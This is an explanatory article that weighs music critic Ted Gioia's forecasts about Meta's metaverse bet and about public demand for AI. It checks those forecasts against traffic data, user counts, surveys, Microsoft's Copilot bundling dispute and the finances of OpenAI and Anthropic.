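# Ted Gioia on AI Hype, AI Business Models and an Investment Bubble

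## Who is Ted Gioia, and why did he doubt the AI business?

Ted Gioia is an American music historian and jazz critic who writes *The Honest Broker*, a newsletter on Substack. Since August 2023 he has argued there that the public does not want artificial intelligence and will not pay for it, and that companies' spending on it is a bubble. He had made one big technology forecast before that, writing in 2021 that Facebook's bet on virtual reality would fail. His reasoning was similar to his later reasoning about AI, and the results of the virtual reality bet are now largely known.

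Ted Gioia became known through music. He has written 12 books, including *The History of Jazz*, taught in Stanford's music department and recorded as a jazz pianist. According to *Ted Gioia: Biography*, on his own website, he also has an MBA from Stanford, consulted at McKinsey and the Boston Consulting Group, and in the 1990s took part in the buyout and stock market listing of Sola International, a maker of eyeglass lenses. He says he has managed businesses with up to $200 million in revenue. An Eastern Kentucky University page, *ted gioia*, lists the same degree and consulting firms in nearly the same words, so it is probably his own text and adds little as a check. He launched his newsletter, *The Honest Broker*, in 2021. An undated sign-up page lists over 118,000 subscribers, and by about September 2024 the newsletter's feed gave the number as "hundreds of thousands". Neither figure separates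 paying readers from free ones.

### Bubbles, revenue and profit

A bubble is a period when prices and investment rise far above what later earnings can justify. High prices alone do not make a bubble, because the earnings that would justify them may still arrive, and young industries normally spend heavily before the income arrives. A bubble bursts when share prices and investment fall a long way and stay down, so a bad day or month on the stock market is not enough.

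Revenue is what customers pay a company, and operating profit is what remains after the costs of running the business. For example, Meta, the parent company of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported revenue of $201.0 billion and costs of $117.7 billion for 2025, which left an operating profit of $83.3 billion (Meta, 2026). A company whose costs exceed its revenue makes an operating loss, no matter how fast its revenue is growing.

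Capital expenditure is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centers, and it reduces profit gradually. Suppose a company pays $10 billion for a data center that should last ten years. Its accountants subtract about $1 billion from profit in each of those years, a charge called depreciation, rather than the full $10 billion in the first year. Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was $72.2 billion, while its charge for depreciation and amortization (the same treatment for intangible assets such as patents) was $18.6 billion.

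So a company can report a healthy profit while spending more cash than it brings in, as can happen during the AI build-out, the construction of data centers and the purchase of chips to train and run AI models. This happened at Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Meta (2026) reported an operating profit of $13.0 billion for the quarter. Its capital expenditure was nearly double that of a year before, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Yang (杨, 2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, a summary for the Chinese news site DoNews, puts capital expenditure at $34.9 billion and cash from operations at $32.8 billion, a shortfall of $2.1 billion.

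### The forecast about virtual reality

In 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, after the metaverse, a digital world where people wearing headsets would appear as animated figures called avatars and could meet friends, hold meetings and go to concerts. *Reality check*, an explainer from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, describes the business plan. Other companies would build apps inside Meta's world, Meta would take a cut of what people spent there, and the data it gathered would help it sell advertising.

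Gioia responded with an article called "Meta Is for Losers". He wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, was betting the company on a new idea, and that "this is a wager he will almost certainly regret". Gioia gave his fullest explanation in March 2023, when he checked on the bet's progress in *Is Facebook's Metaverse Turning Into a Ghost Town?*

By then Meta was reportedly spending $1 billion a month on the project. Gioia did not treat the spending as evidence of demand and asked how many people visited. In February 2022 Meta had announced 300,000 monthly users, which he pointed out was one-hundredth of one percent of Facebook's 3 billion. Some months later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that there were 200,000 regular users and that most newcomers quit after a month.

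He then considered Meta's own employees, who had the most reason to like the product. Vishal Shah, the executive in charge of the metaverse, had asked them in an internal memo why they did not love what they had built enough to use it all the time. Gioia also considered the price. Meta's two headsets cost $429.99 and $999.99, but the company had grown up giving its services away and had little experience persuading the public to buy anything.

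His two figures, a billion dollars a month and 200,000 regular users, work out to $5,000 per user per month. This somewhat overstates the spending per user, because the billion also paid for hardware and research unrelated to the virtual world those users were visiting.

The reports that newcomers left within a month and that the staff stayed away were much stronger evidence than the small number of users, because a growing product tends to keep the people who try it. Low user numbers alone don't show that a product will fail, since every successful product once had few users. The apparent drop from 300,000 to 200,000 is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure came from Meta and the other from a newspaper, and "monthly" and "regular" users may not be the same people.

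Among the jokes, Gioia also asked whether the metaverse was a good idea that had come too early, like the Plato computer learning system of 1960, a 1950 scheme for shopping by screen called Vis-O-Matic, and the Palm Pilot, a handheld organizer. On that reading, his forecast was about one company's spending on one product at one time, and virtual reality could still succeed decades later without proving him wrong. By October 2024 he was less patient, and titled another post "How Virtual Reality Died".

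### What became of the bet

Meta's later losses have borne out Gioia's doubts about its spending. Meta reports the results of its headsets, smart glasses and metaverse software as Reality Labs. Meta reported that the division lost $17.7 billion in 2024. In 2025 it lost $19.2 billion on revenue of $2.2 billion, spending almost ten dollars for every dollar it took in. The monthly loss by then was about $1.6 billion, well above the spending that had already struck Gioia as absurd. RTÉ puts the total loss from 2019 to 2025 at $88 billion. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) has the total still approaching $88 billion in the middle of 2026, probably because its count starts later. The losses have slowly begun to narrow. Yang reports a loss of $4.1 billion on revenue of $443 million for the third quarter of 2026, and Meta expects to lose $18 billion to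 $19 billion over the whole year and about $15 billion in 2027.

"Ghost town" was a fair description of Horizon Worlds, though three years early. The app, in which Meta's metaverse was supposed to happen, has now mostly left the headset. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced in a notice to headset owners that it would become mobile-only, leaving the headset store by the end of the month and virtual reality altogether after 15 June. Fans protested, and within days Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, partly reversed the decision. Road to VR's *Meta to Keep Existing 'Horizon Worlds' VR Experiences on Life Support* quotes his explanation that existing games would go on working in headsets. Whitfield (2026), in *Horizon Worlds Leaves VR for Good on Sunday*, reported in June that creators would lose the tools to build, publish or update worlds in virtual reality on the 15th. People can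 still visit some of the existing worlds in a headset.

Some of the $88 billion produced results. RTÉ points to the smart glasses Meta makes with Ray-Ban and Oakley, funded from the same budget, and to Meta's lead in what remains of the headset market. It is therefore wrong to count the whole sum as the cost of the metaverse, as people often do.

Gioia's forecast for Facebook as a company was much worse than his forecast for its product. In *How Web Platforms Collapse*, written in late 2022, he argued that the metaverse was only a symptom of Facebook's shift from serving its users to controlling them. He said it hid posts unless someone paid to promote them, removed search options, and made it impossible to opt out of its messaging service. He described Facebook as already collapsing, and suggested that Zuckerberg might soon offer a bigger example of a fallen empire than Sears, the department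 store chain. This seemed plausible at the time, since Meta was the worst-performing stock of the year in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and had just dismissed 11,000 people.

The collapse did not come. Meta reported that 3.58 billion people a day used at least one of its apps in December 2025, 7% more than a year before. It also reported that revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 26% in the third quarter of 2026. Operating profit fell 37% in that quarter, but Yang attributes $9.9 billion of costs to a settlement with American state attorneys general, without which profit would have risen. Gioia could still be partly right, because the user count covers all of Meta's apps, and Facebook itself could have lost users without the total falling. But his larger claim was that users would eventually punish a company that treated them badly, and the advertisers, who pay Meta, show no sign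 of doing so. They bought more ads from Meta in 2025 and paid 9% more for each.

So Gioia correctly predicted what people would use, but he misjudged how the failure would affect Meta. Zuckerberg may have regretted the bet, but he could afford it. RTÉ calculates that Meta made $272 billion in profit between 2019 and 2025, even after Reality Labs' losses.

Gioia was one of many people who doubted the metaverse. RTÉ recalls that it met with scepticism and outright scorn from the start. In *Oh no how what will happen to my pretend-mansion now?*, Karpf (2026) says he too predicted the failure in 2021, and thinks it was very predictable. Gioia's correct forecast is therefore weaker evidence of his skill than if he had made it alone.

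### From virtual reality to AI

In the March 2023 post, Gioia also treated AI as the winner. While Zuckerberg was spending heavily on the metaverse, he wrote, "the real buzz in tech turned out to be AI", and Google and Microsoft were exploiting the fashion while Meta watched. When Zuckerberg said that AI was now his largest investment, Gioia guessed that he was bluffing, because the metaverse had reduced the profits and cash he would need. That guess now looks wrong, since Yang reports a forecast that Meta's capital expenditure will be $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 alone, and AI is the main reason for the increase.

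Five months later Gioia set spending aside and asked the same questions about AI itself, namely who uses the product and who pays for it. These are good questions, but they were unusually easy to answer for Horizon Worlds, which had few users and earned little from them. A product that a great many people use but only some pay for is harder to judge this way, because one also needs to know how fast the paying group is growing and what it costs to serve everyone else. Neither can be determined from a count of users on a single date. Karpf, who has no fondness for the metaverse, calls the analogy between the metaverse and AI "interesting-but-inexact".

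Gioia's main posts on the AI business up to the end of 2025 are these:

- August 2023: demand for AI is already shrinking.
- July 2025: the public does not want AI and will not pay for it.
- August 2025: the AI boom looks like a bubble near its top. Paying subscribers saw this first, and Gioia (2025) unlocked it as *Is the Bubble Bursting?* on 2 September.
- 30 October 2025: a further post on the bubble, and on whether it has burst.

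## Was demand for AI already shrinking in 2023?

Visits to ChatGPT's website fell in the summer of 2023, and Gioia concluded that the public was losing interest in AI. The decline was brief, and ChatGPT now has about twelve times as many weekly users as at the end of that year. He was right, though, that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had gained nothing from adding a chatbot.

Ted Gioia published *Ugly Numbers from Microsoft and ChatGPT Reveal that AI Demand is Already Shrinking* in *The Honest Broker* in August 2023, when OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was nine months old. In the subtitle, he wrote that AI was flourishing only in "shamming, spamming & scamming". He wrote that Microsoft had spent $10 billion on AI so that Bing could overtake Google, but Bing's share of searches was stuck at 3% and had slipped slightly since January. Traffic to ChatGPT's site was shrinking too. Real breakthroughs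 grow very fast in their early days, he argued, as radio, electricity and the smartphone did, even though consumers had to spend a lot of money on them. Microsoft was giving its chatbot away, and Bing still wasn't growing. He thought this looked like "a fad or craze" and expected the situation to get worse.

### The fall in visits

The traffic figures in the news that summer came from Similarweb, which estimates how many people visit websites. Fortune (2023) reported that visits to ChatGPT's site fell 9.7% worldwide and 10.3% in the United States in June, while the number of separate visitors fell 5.7%. Visits fell by about another 10% in July. In September, after Gioia's post, Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT traffic slips again for third month in a row* (2023) reported a smaller fall of 3.2% in August, to 1.43 billion visits. That left traffic about a fifth below its level in May. By then, the number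 of separate visitors had risen slightly, from 180 million to 180.5 million.

So Gioia had his facts right, and other measures were falling too. The average time people spent on the site had fallen every month since March, from 8.7 minutes to 7 by August. According to Gizmodo, downloads of ChatGPT's iPhone app declined in June.

### Should visitors have been doubling every few weeks?

Gioia's standard was much too high. If AI really worked, he wrote, "visitors to ChatGPT should be doubling every few weeks". ChatGPT had passed 100 million monthly users within a few months of its launch. Seven more doublings would give it 12.8 billion users, more than the world's population of about 8 billion. At three weeks per doubling, that would take 21 weeks, so ChatGPT could not have met this standard for even half a year. Birchtree's *Basing one's whole argument on an irrelevant metric*, a blogger's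 reply from the time, made the same point without the calculation.

The standard doesn't follow from the S-curve either, although Gioia appealed to it and said that people had once called him the "King of the S-Curves". An S-curve is the usual path of adoption, which starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off once most likely users have joined. In its simplest mathematical form, the logistic curve, percentage growth is proportional to the share of likely users who have not yet joined, so it slows from the beginning and is half its initial rate when half of them have joined. Even a technology that spreads very quickly, from 10% of homes to 80% in nine years, doubles only three times, or once every three years on average.

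An S-curve describes how many people have adopted something, but he measured website visits, which also depend on how often people come back. In August 2023, the number of visitors rose slightly while the number of visits fell.

Still, Gioia's idea was reasonable. An S-curve levels off, but it does not normally turn downward after nine months. Two monthly falls of 10% in traffic to such a young product were a warning, and if they had continued for a year, he would probably have been right to call it a craze. But while he had reports of newcomers quitting Meta's virtual world, here he had only a dip in total traffic, which has more possible explanations.

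### The objections at the time

The most common explanation was the school holidays. Pastis (2023) had reported this explanation in early July, weeks before Gioia's post, in *ChatGPT suddenly 'isn't booming anymore,' Google A.I. researcher says*. A reader commented at *The Honest Broker* that it would be shocking if use did not pick up once school started.

That prediction held up well. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT traffic falls for the third month in a row, data shows* reported that American visits rose 0.4% in August, around the time schools reopened, while worldwide visits were still falling. By the start of October, Similarweb reported that traffic was growing again.

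School holidays can't fully explain the drop in ChatGPT's traffic. Gizmodo noted that growth had already slowed in March and slumped in May, when most schools were open. If a school break could remove so many visits, much of ChatGPT's early use must have been homework, which partly supports Gioia's complaint that cheaters were taking full advantage of AI. But pupils who return every term still create demand.

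The other main objection was that website visits missed much of ChatGPT's use. Birchtree pointed out that site traffic excluded the thousands of apps and services that ran on OpenAI's models, including OpenAI's own phone app. The blogger had stopped visiting the site but used ChatGPT every day through another program. The fall in iPhone downloads weakens this objection only slightly. It suggests that visitors had not simply moved to their phones, but downloads count only new installations, and people can keep using an app they already have.

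Some of Gioia's readers agreed with him. Others described their own use, including a software engineer who paid for ChatGPT and said it was worth paying more for. Another reader told Gioia to forget S-curves and look up the "hype cycle", a pattern in which excitement peaks and collapses before slow growth follows. That reader suggested Gioia look again in a year or two, "when it didn't collapse after all".

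### What happened to ChatGPT's users

The best later evidence is the number of weekly users, the people who used ChatGPT at least once in a given week, whether or not they paid. All the counts below originally came from OpenAI. Moon (문, 2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, an article for a Korean news site, gives most of the milestones up to February 2026, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) gives the one for July 2025. The later counts come from BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

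| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| By November 2023 | over 100 million |
| August 2024 | over 200 million |
| End of July 2025 | over 700 million |
| October 2025 | over 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| End of July 2026 | over 1 billion |
| End of September 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| Early December 2026 | over 1.2 billion |

Demand was not shrinking in any lasting sense. The table also shows that Gioia's standard would have badly misled anyone who kept using it. ChatGPT gained more than a billion weekly users after his post, but the number of users never doubled in a few weeks. Even in the fastest stretch, from August 2024 to October 2025, doubling took about seven months.

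Growth has been uneven since then. According to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026), OpenAI had meant to reach a billion by the end of 2025, so it was seven months late. Moon blames competition from Google and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. OpenAI then added 200 million users in two months, and its published figure has barely changed since the end of September. It is too early to tell whether this is the top of the S-curve, because OpenAI publishes round numbers and two months is a short time.

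The counts are also somewhat too high. Radar Digital, citing a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, reports that the company counts logged-in users by account and everyone else by cookie, a small file stored in the browser. Someone who has two accounts, or who visits on both a phone and a laptop without logging in, can be counted twice. It's also unclear when OpenAI began to include people who had not logged in, so part of the growth may come from a change in the counting. These problems don't make Gioia's claim correct, because even if half of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, the remaining 600 million would be six times the figure for late 2023.

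ChatGPT is also no longer the only very large AI service. In *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*, Battelle (2026) wrote in September that more than a billion people were using AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine. This is weaker evidence of demand than ChatGPT's user count, because Google put AI Mode in front of people who were already using its search engine.

### How many Americans use AI, and for what?

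A survey avoids OpenAI's counting problems by asking people directly. Ipsos (2026), a polling company, questioned 2,021 American adults on 3–6 March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI's progress. In the previous week, 31% had used ChatGPT, 21% Google's Gemini and 11% Microsoft's Copilot, while 49% had used no AI service. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

Most of this use was light. Of the people who used AI that week, 34% used it on only one day, while 16%, or about 8% of all adults, used it nearly every day. Even on their busiest day, 62% of users used it for just one or two quick tasks.

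Researchers had already argued about how to read such figures. Goldman (2024), in *Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption*, described a study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI, compared with 20% for personal computers three years after their introduction. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, called the pace "glacial" compared with what AI's promoters had predicted. He said the 40% would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in a month, whereas people who spent thousands of dollars on an early computer used it far more. Gioia had reasoned instead that a free product should spread even faster than an expensive one. Generative AI did spread faster than the personal computer, but people can try a free product without caring much about it. OpenAI reports in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that its users deepen their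 use over time, though this is the company's account of its own product.

Few people were paying for AI themselves. Ipsos asked about each service separately, so the rows below overlap and cannot be added together.

| Service | Adults who pay for a subscription | Adults whose employer or school pays |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini | 3% | 3% |
| Claude | 1% | 1% |
| Copilot | 5% | 10% |

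The Copilot row includes people who get it as part of Microsoft 365 office software, so many of them may not have set out to buy AI. Of the 373 people who had used AI for their jobs that week, half used only a personal subscription or no subscription, while a third used a service their employer provided and 11% used both.

The survey is also evidence against Gioia's claim that AI flourished only in spam and scams. Of those who had used AI that week, 80% had at some point used it to look up information or get recommendations, 59% to write or edit text, and 37% for technical work such as programming or data analysis. Surveys are unlikely to find fraudsters by asking, so Gioia may be right that they benefited from AI, but he was wrong to say "only". The engineer in his comments was a counterexample even in 2023. Gioia had asked who was buying AI-written books, preferring AI songs or relying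 on AI journalism, and answered that he didn't know anybody who did. Those were fair questions for a music critic, but they left out most of the ways people were using AI.

### Was he right about Bing?

Gioia's claim about Bing was accurate. It probably came from a *Wall Street Journal* article of that month, which Benton Institute's *Even AI Hasn't Helped Microsoft's Bing Chip Away at Google's Search Dominance* (2023) summarizes. The data came from StatCounter, a web analytics firm. Search Engine Land's *The new Bing has failed to take any market share from Google* (2023) gives Bing's share in these data as 3.03% of searches worldwide in January 2023, the month before Microsoft announced the chatbot, and 2.99% in July. ComScore, another measurement firm, found that Bing's visits fell 6% between February and July.

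Microsoft objected that outside firms were missing people who went straight to Bing's chat page. StatCounter replied that it did count that traffic. Similarweb, which saw only slight growth at Bing, acknowledged that it might be missing some chats in a sidebar of Microsoft's browser. A Microsoft executive said that internal data showed Bing taking share from Google but gave no numbers, so there is little reason to prefer Microsoft's account.

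Bing has since grown slowly. MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), which also uses StatCounter's data, puts its worldwide share at 4.85% for January to September 2026, against 90.42% for Google. When Microsoft launched the chatbot, it said that each percentage point taken from Google could add $2 billion in revenue. By that measure, the rise would be worth a little under $4 billion if all of it came from Google, but nobody has shown that the chatbot caused it. In the United States, Bing may not have gained at all. BloggersPassion, a blog that collects such statistics, gives it a 7.41% share in 2026, while Search Engine Land reported 7.82% in November 2022, before the chatbot existed.

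Gioia mistakenly treated Bing as a test of AI search in general. He wrote that everybody was supposed to prefer AI to conventional search, and "it turns out that nobody cares". By November 2026, OpenAI executive Adam Fry was saying that ChatGPT handled about one search-like query for every five at Google, according to *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). That would make ChatGPT several times the size of Bing. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, and Google says its search volume is at a record high. Many people did start searching with AI, but mostly through ChatGPT and Google, and Microsoft's early start did little for Bing.

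## Are people willing to pay for AI?

Ted Gioia was right in 2025 that most people spend nothing on AI. But the figure he relied on came from a narrower question than he suggested, and businesses have since bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI. His argument about bundling was stronger. Bundling means adding AI to a product people already buy, often at a higher price and without letting them choose the AI separately.

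Gioia made the argument in July 2025, in "The Force-Feeding of AI on an Unwilling Public", which Patheos' *Making Us Buy AI That We Don’t Want* quotes at length. He cited a finding that only 8% of the public would pay for AI, and asked whether any innovation that helped society had ever had so few willing buyers. Everybody wanted electricity, radios, telephones, refrigerators and the internet, he wrote, and "They paid for it. They enjoyed it." Because AI companies couldn't sell their product that way, they attached it to things people already needed and charged everyone. This hid their losses and let them "pretend that users have totally embraced the new tech". Gioia wanted laws requiring companies to be open about AI and to let customers opt in, according to the blogger samchasler (2025), in *Am I Chicken Little?*

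### Where the 8% came from

The 8% matches a survey by the technology site ZDNET and the research firm Aberdeen, published two months before Gioia's post. Jikguard's *Only 8% of Americans would pay extra for AI* (2025), a repost of ZDNET's article, describes the survey's method. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,354 American adults online on 6–10 March 2025 and weighted the answers to represent all adults. Of these, 8% said they would pay extra for AI in their products and services, 71% said they would not pay extra for AI assistant features, and the remaining 21% apparently gave neither answer. Even among adults under 29, only 16% would pay extra.

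This question is narrower than whether people would pay for AI at all. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT, or whose employer buys AI for them, could honestly say they would not pay more for a phone or word processor with AI in it.

The same survey supports Gioia's complaint about bundling. Thirty-one percent of respondents said they would stop using a product if they could not turn off its AI assistant, and another 38% said they might. Yet each AI feature YouGov asked about had at least some value for a majority of respondents, with 58% saying so of photo editing. Many people seem to have found the features mildly useful but not worth a higher price.

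EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* treated the 71% as a sign of growing resistance, because only 45% had said they wouldn't pay in a YouGov survey the previous September. The earlier question was only about smartphones, so the two figures can't establish a trend.

What people spend is a better test. Verasight's *Eight in ten Americans who recently used AI spent nothing on AI* reports a survey of 993 people from 30 July to 4 August 2025, a few weeks after Gioia's post. Respondents were asked how much of their own money they had spent on AI in the past 30 days, including add-ons to services they already had. About 83% of recent users had spent nothing, 5% less than $10, and 12% at least $10. The share of all adults who paid would be lower, and in the Ipsos survey of March 2026 only 4% of adults paid for ChatGPT themselves.

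Gioia was therefore right that most people were not paying. His comparison with earlier inventions is less convincing. Hardly anyone pays to search the web, and American households bought radios, but advertisers paid for most of the programs. A technology can be popular and profitable even if few users pay for it directly, as long as someone else does.

### Copilot and the hidden cheaper plan

Microsoft's pricing is the best evidence for Gioia's view of bundling. In January 2025, the company added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the home versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. It also raised the American price by $3 a month, the first increase since the product's release (Microsoft, 2025). The annual price of the Personal plan rose 43%, from $70 to $100, according to TechSpot. For a limited time, existing subscribers could avoid the increase by switching to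 a "Classic" plan without AI.

In Australia, Microsoft did not tell subscribers about the Classic plan when it announced the increase. The consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued the company in October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers that they could accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. The Personal plan rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars a year. Customers could find the Classic plan only by clicking "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

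Ten days later Microsoft apologized and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to the cheaper plan by the end of 2025 (Dudley-Nicholson, *Microsoft apologises for AI confusion, offers refunds*). Microsoft is still fighting the case. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, Microsoft accepts that its emails left out the Classic plan, but argues that regular new features are the essence of subscription software and that Classic was a "retention offer" for people who were already leaving. Maddocks expects the company to have difficulty persuading the court, which had not ruled by July 2026.

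Two European regulators are investigating the same price rise. The Italian Competition Authority is concerned that Microsoft moved customers to the more expensive plan by default. In *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Personal plan in Britain costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has so far made no finding against Microsoft, according to its *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case*.

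This is close to what Gioia described. The ACCC's chair believes many customers would have chosen the Classic plan if they had known about it. But most companies would rather not advertise a cheaper plan, even to customers who like the new features, so Microsoft's silence does not prove that people would have rejected Copilot. The number of Australians who took the refund and switched would be better evidence.

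Other signs suggested that Copilot was unpopular with consumers. In spring 2025, Slashdot's *Consumers Aren't Flocking to Microsoft's AI Tool 'Copilot'* relayed a report that Microsoft's finance chief had shown executives a chart in which the number of consumer Copilot users had barely changed over the past year. Businesses have complaints too. An opinion piece in CPO Magazine says that Microsoft is ending two stand-alone plans for storing and sharing files, so business customers will have to buy larger packages that include Copilot and cost 5 to 10 times as much.

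Gioia was also right that bundling makes demand hard to measure. When a household pays $30 more a year for Microsoft 365, outsiders cannot tell how much of that it would have paid for Copilot alone. Bundling is less effective at hiding losses, because the cost of running AI still reduces the total profit that a listed company must report. It also does not explain why people seek out AI apps. The technology writer Anil Dash, quoted in Willison (2025), agreed that much of AI's spread came from bundling, but noted that AI apps topped nearly every app store because people chose to download them.

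### Does the public dislike AI?

Gioia believed that people distrusted or even hated AI, "and more so with each passing month". One of his examples, quoted in *They Praised AI at SXSW—and the Audience Started Booing* (Pam, 2024), came from South by Southwest, a technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. In March 2024, the organizers showed a video of speakers praising AI, and the audience booed. It booed loudest when Peter Deng of OpenAI said that AI "fundamentally makes us more human". Gioia called the event a debacle and a "reality check for the technocracy".

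An article from USC Annenberg, a journalism and communication school, described the reaction as remarkable because no audience was friendlier to new technology. But Quartz reports that the video ran before the premiere of a romantic comedy, *The Fall Guy*. Citing *Variety*, it says many of those booing were probably writers and actors, who had spent much of 2023 on strike, partly over AI. They had particular reasons to be hostile, so the incident is weak evidence about the general public.

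Later polling supports Gioia much better. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman blames AI companies for the public's hostility. He says they claimed that their technology would transform the economy, partly to impress investors and partly to frighten businesses into buying it.

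Gioia mistakenly treated dislike of AI as a sign that people would not use or buy it. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of weekly users while American opinion of AI was getting worse. People can fear what a technology will do to their jobs and still find it useful, and employees may have little say in whether they use it.

### The claims of August 2025

A month later, in the post where he argued that AI was a bubble, Gioia wrote that there was "no indication" consumers would pay for the data centers companies were building. Fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were paid business accounts, and he said there were no more of these accounts than paying Substack subscribers.

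ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users at the end of July 2025, so 1% would have been about 7 million accounts. Even if Gioia's figure was correct, it left out everyone who bought their own subscription, as well as companies that build OpenAI's models into their own software. Those companies pay for the computing they use and do not need ChatGPT accounts.

Individual subscribers turned out to matter a great deal. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That is about 8% of its 1.2 billion weekly users, which happens to be the percentage Gioia had cited as proof that the public did not want AI. Huxiu points out that few internet companies have ever had so many paying customers.

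Gioia also wrote that "most of ChatGPT's traffic disappears when students go on summer vacation", but the evidence does not support "most". Visits to the site fell by about a fifth between May and August 2023. In 2025, OpenAI reported 700 million weekly users in the middle of the American school holidays, so most users had clearly not left, though students may well have used ChatGPT less often that summer.

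His claim that the big technology companies had not created any "meaningful stand-alone businesses" from AI was more reasonable. He pointed out that Meta and Google still made almost all their money from advertising, and that Microsoft was adding AI to existing products. But companies can earn money from AI by using it to improve what they already sell. He also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no older business to attach AI to, so their sales are the clearest test of whether customers will pay for it.

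### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Gioia published his August post during the earlier quarter.

Anthropic was also close to covering its costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss, which also counts financing and accounting items, was $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026). However, $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment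 related to financing agreements, not a cost of serving customers.

OpenAI is in a much weaker position than Anthropic. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
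|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | about 47% | about 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | about $1.35 |

These figures contradict Gioia's claim that people would not pay for AI, but only partly rebut his claim about losses. Customers paid a great deal for OpenAI's products, but the company spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in.

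### Who is paying?

Business spending explains much of the gap between these revenues and the consumer surveys. A company can buy subscriptions for its staff or pay for each use of a model, and surveys that ask people what they would personally pay don't capture this spending. Landymore describes Anthropic as dominating the business market.

Programmers are especially important customers. In October, S&P Global (2025) reported that 38% of the organizations it surveyed expected to use generative AI for programming within a year. Among telecommunications companies, the figure was 51%. It also found that organizations had introduced generative AI faster than they had planned. Some of the money reaches AI companies indirectly. For example, a programmer may pay for Cursor, a code editor, which pays OpenAI and other companies for their models.

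People who work for themselves are more likely to pay for AI directly. The newsletter Tech Brew (2024) surveyed its readers and found that 43% of business owners and 31% of freelancers paid for AI tools. These percentages are probably higher than in the whole workforce, because Tech Brew's readers are unusually interested in technology, but the survey suggests that people pay more readily when AI helps them earn money.

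Gioia had partly anticipated this objection, writing that business purchases "must eventually be paid for (directly or indirectly) by actual consumers". This is true, but those consumers do not have to want AI. A bank that uses AI to write software more cheaply can recover the cost of the AI through its ordinary fees, as it does with the cost of its computers. Such purchases make sense only if AI saves businesses more than it costs them.

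### Are businesses getting their money's worth?

Many people are not willing to pay for AI, at least not yet. In his August post, Gioia wrote that 75% of corporate AI projects had failed to meet expectations, citing only "surveys". According to a later Tom's Hardware article, *More than half of CEOs report seeing no benefits from AI deployment*, only 12% of business leaders reported both higher revenue and lower costs. This is a stricter test than whether AI helped at all, and a project can disappoint its managers and still be worth keeping. But if most buyers see no benefit, some of today's AI revenue comes from experiments that companies may abandon.

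Some use inside companies is also involuntary. One reader of the Tom's Hardware article described an employer that required every project to include AI unless senior managers approved an exception. A single anonymous comment proves little, but such a policy would be a workplace version of Gioia's complaint. An employer that buys AI for fear of falling behind adds to an AI company's revenue even if its staff find the product useless.

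Buyers are also sensitive to price. G2 (2026), a software review company, asked 350 people about paying 20% more for AI. For 27% it was a dealbreaker, while 58% called it a hard sell but acceptable if the value was clear. Only 12% would readily pay that much or more for something with strong or essential value. Microsoft's price increase for American households was about twice the 20% in G2's question.

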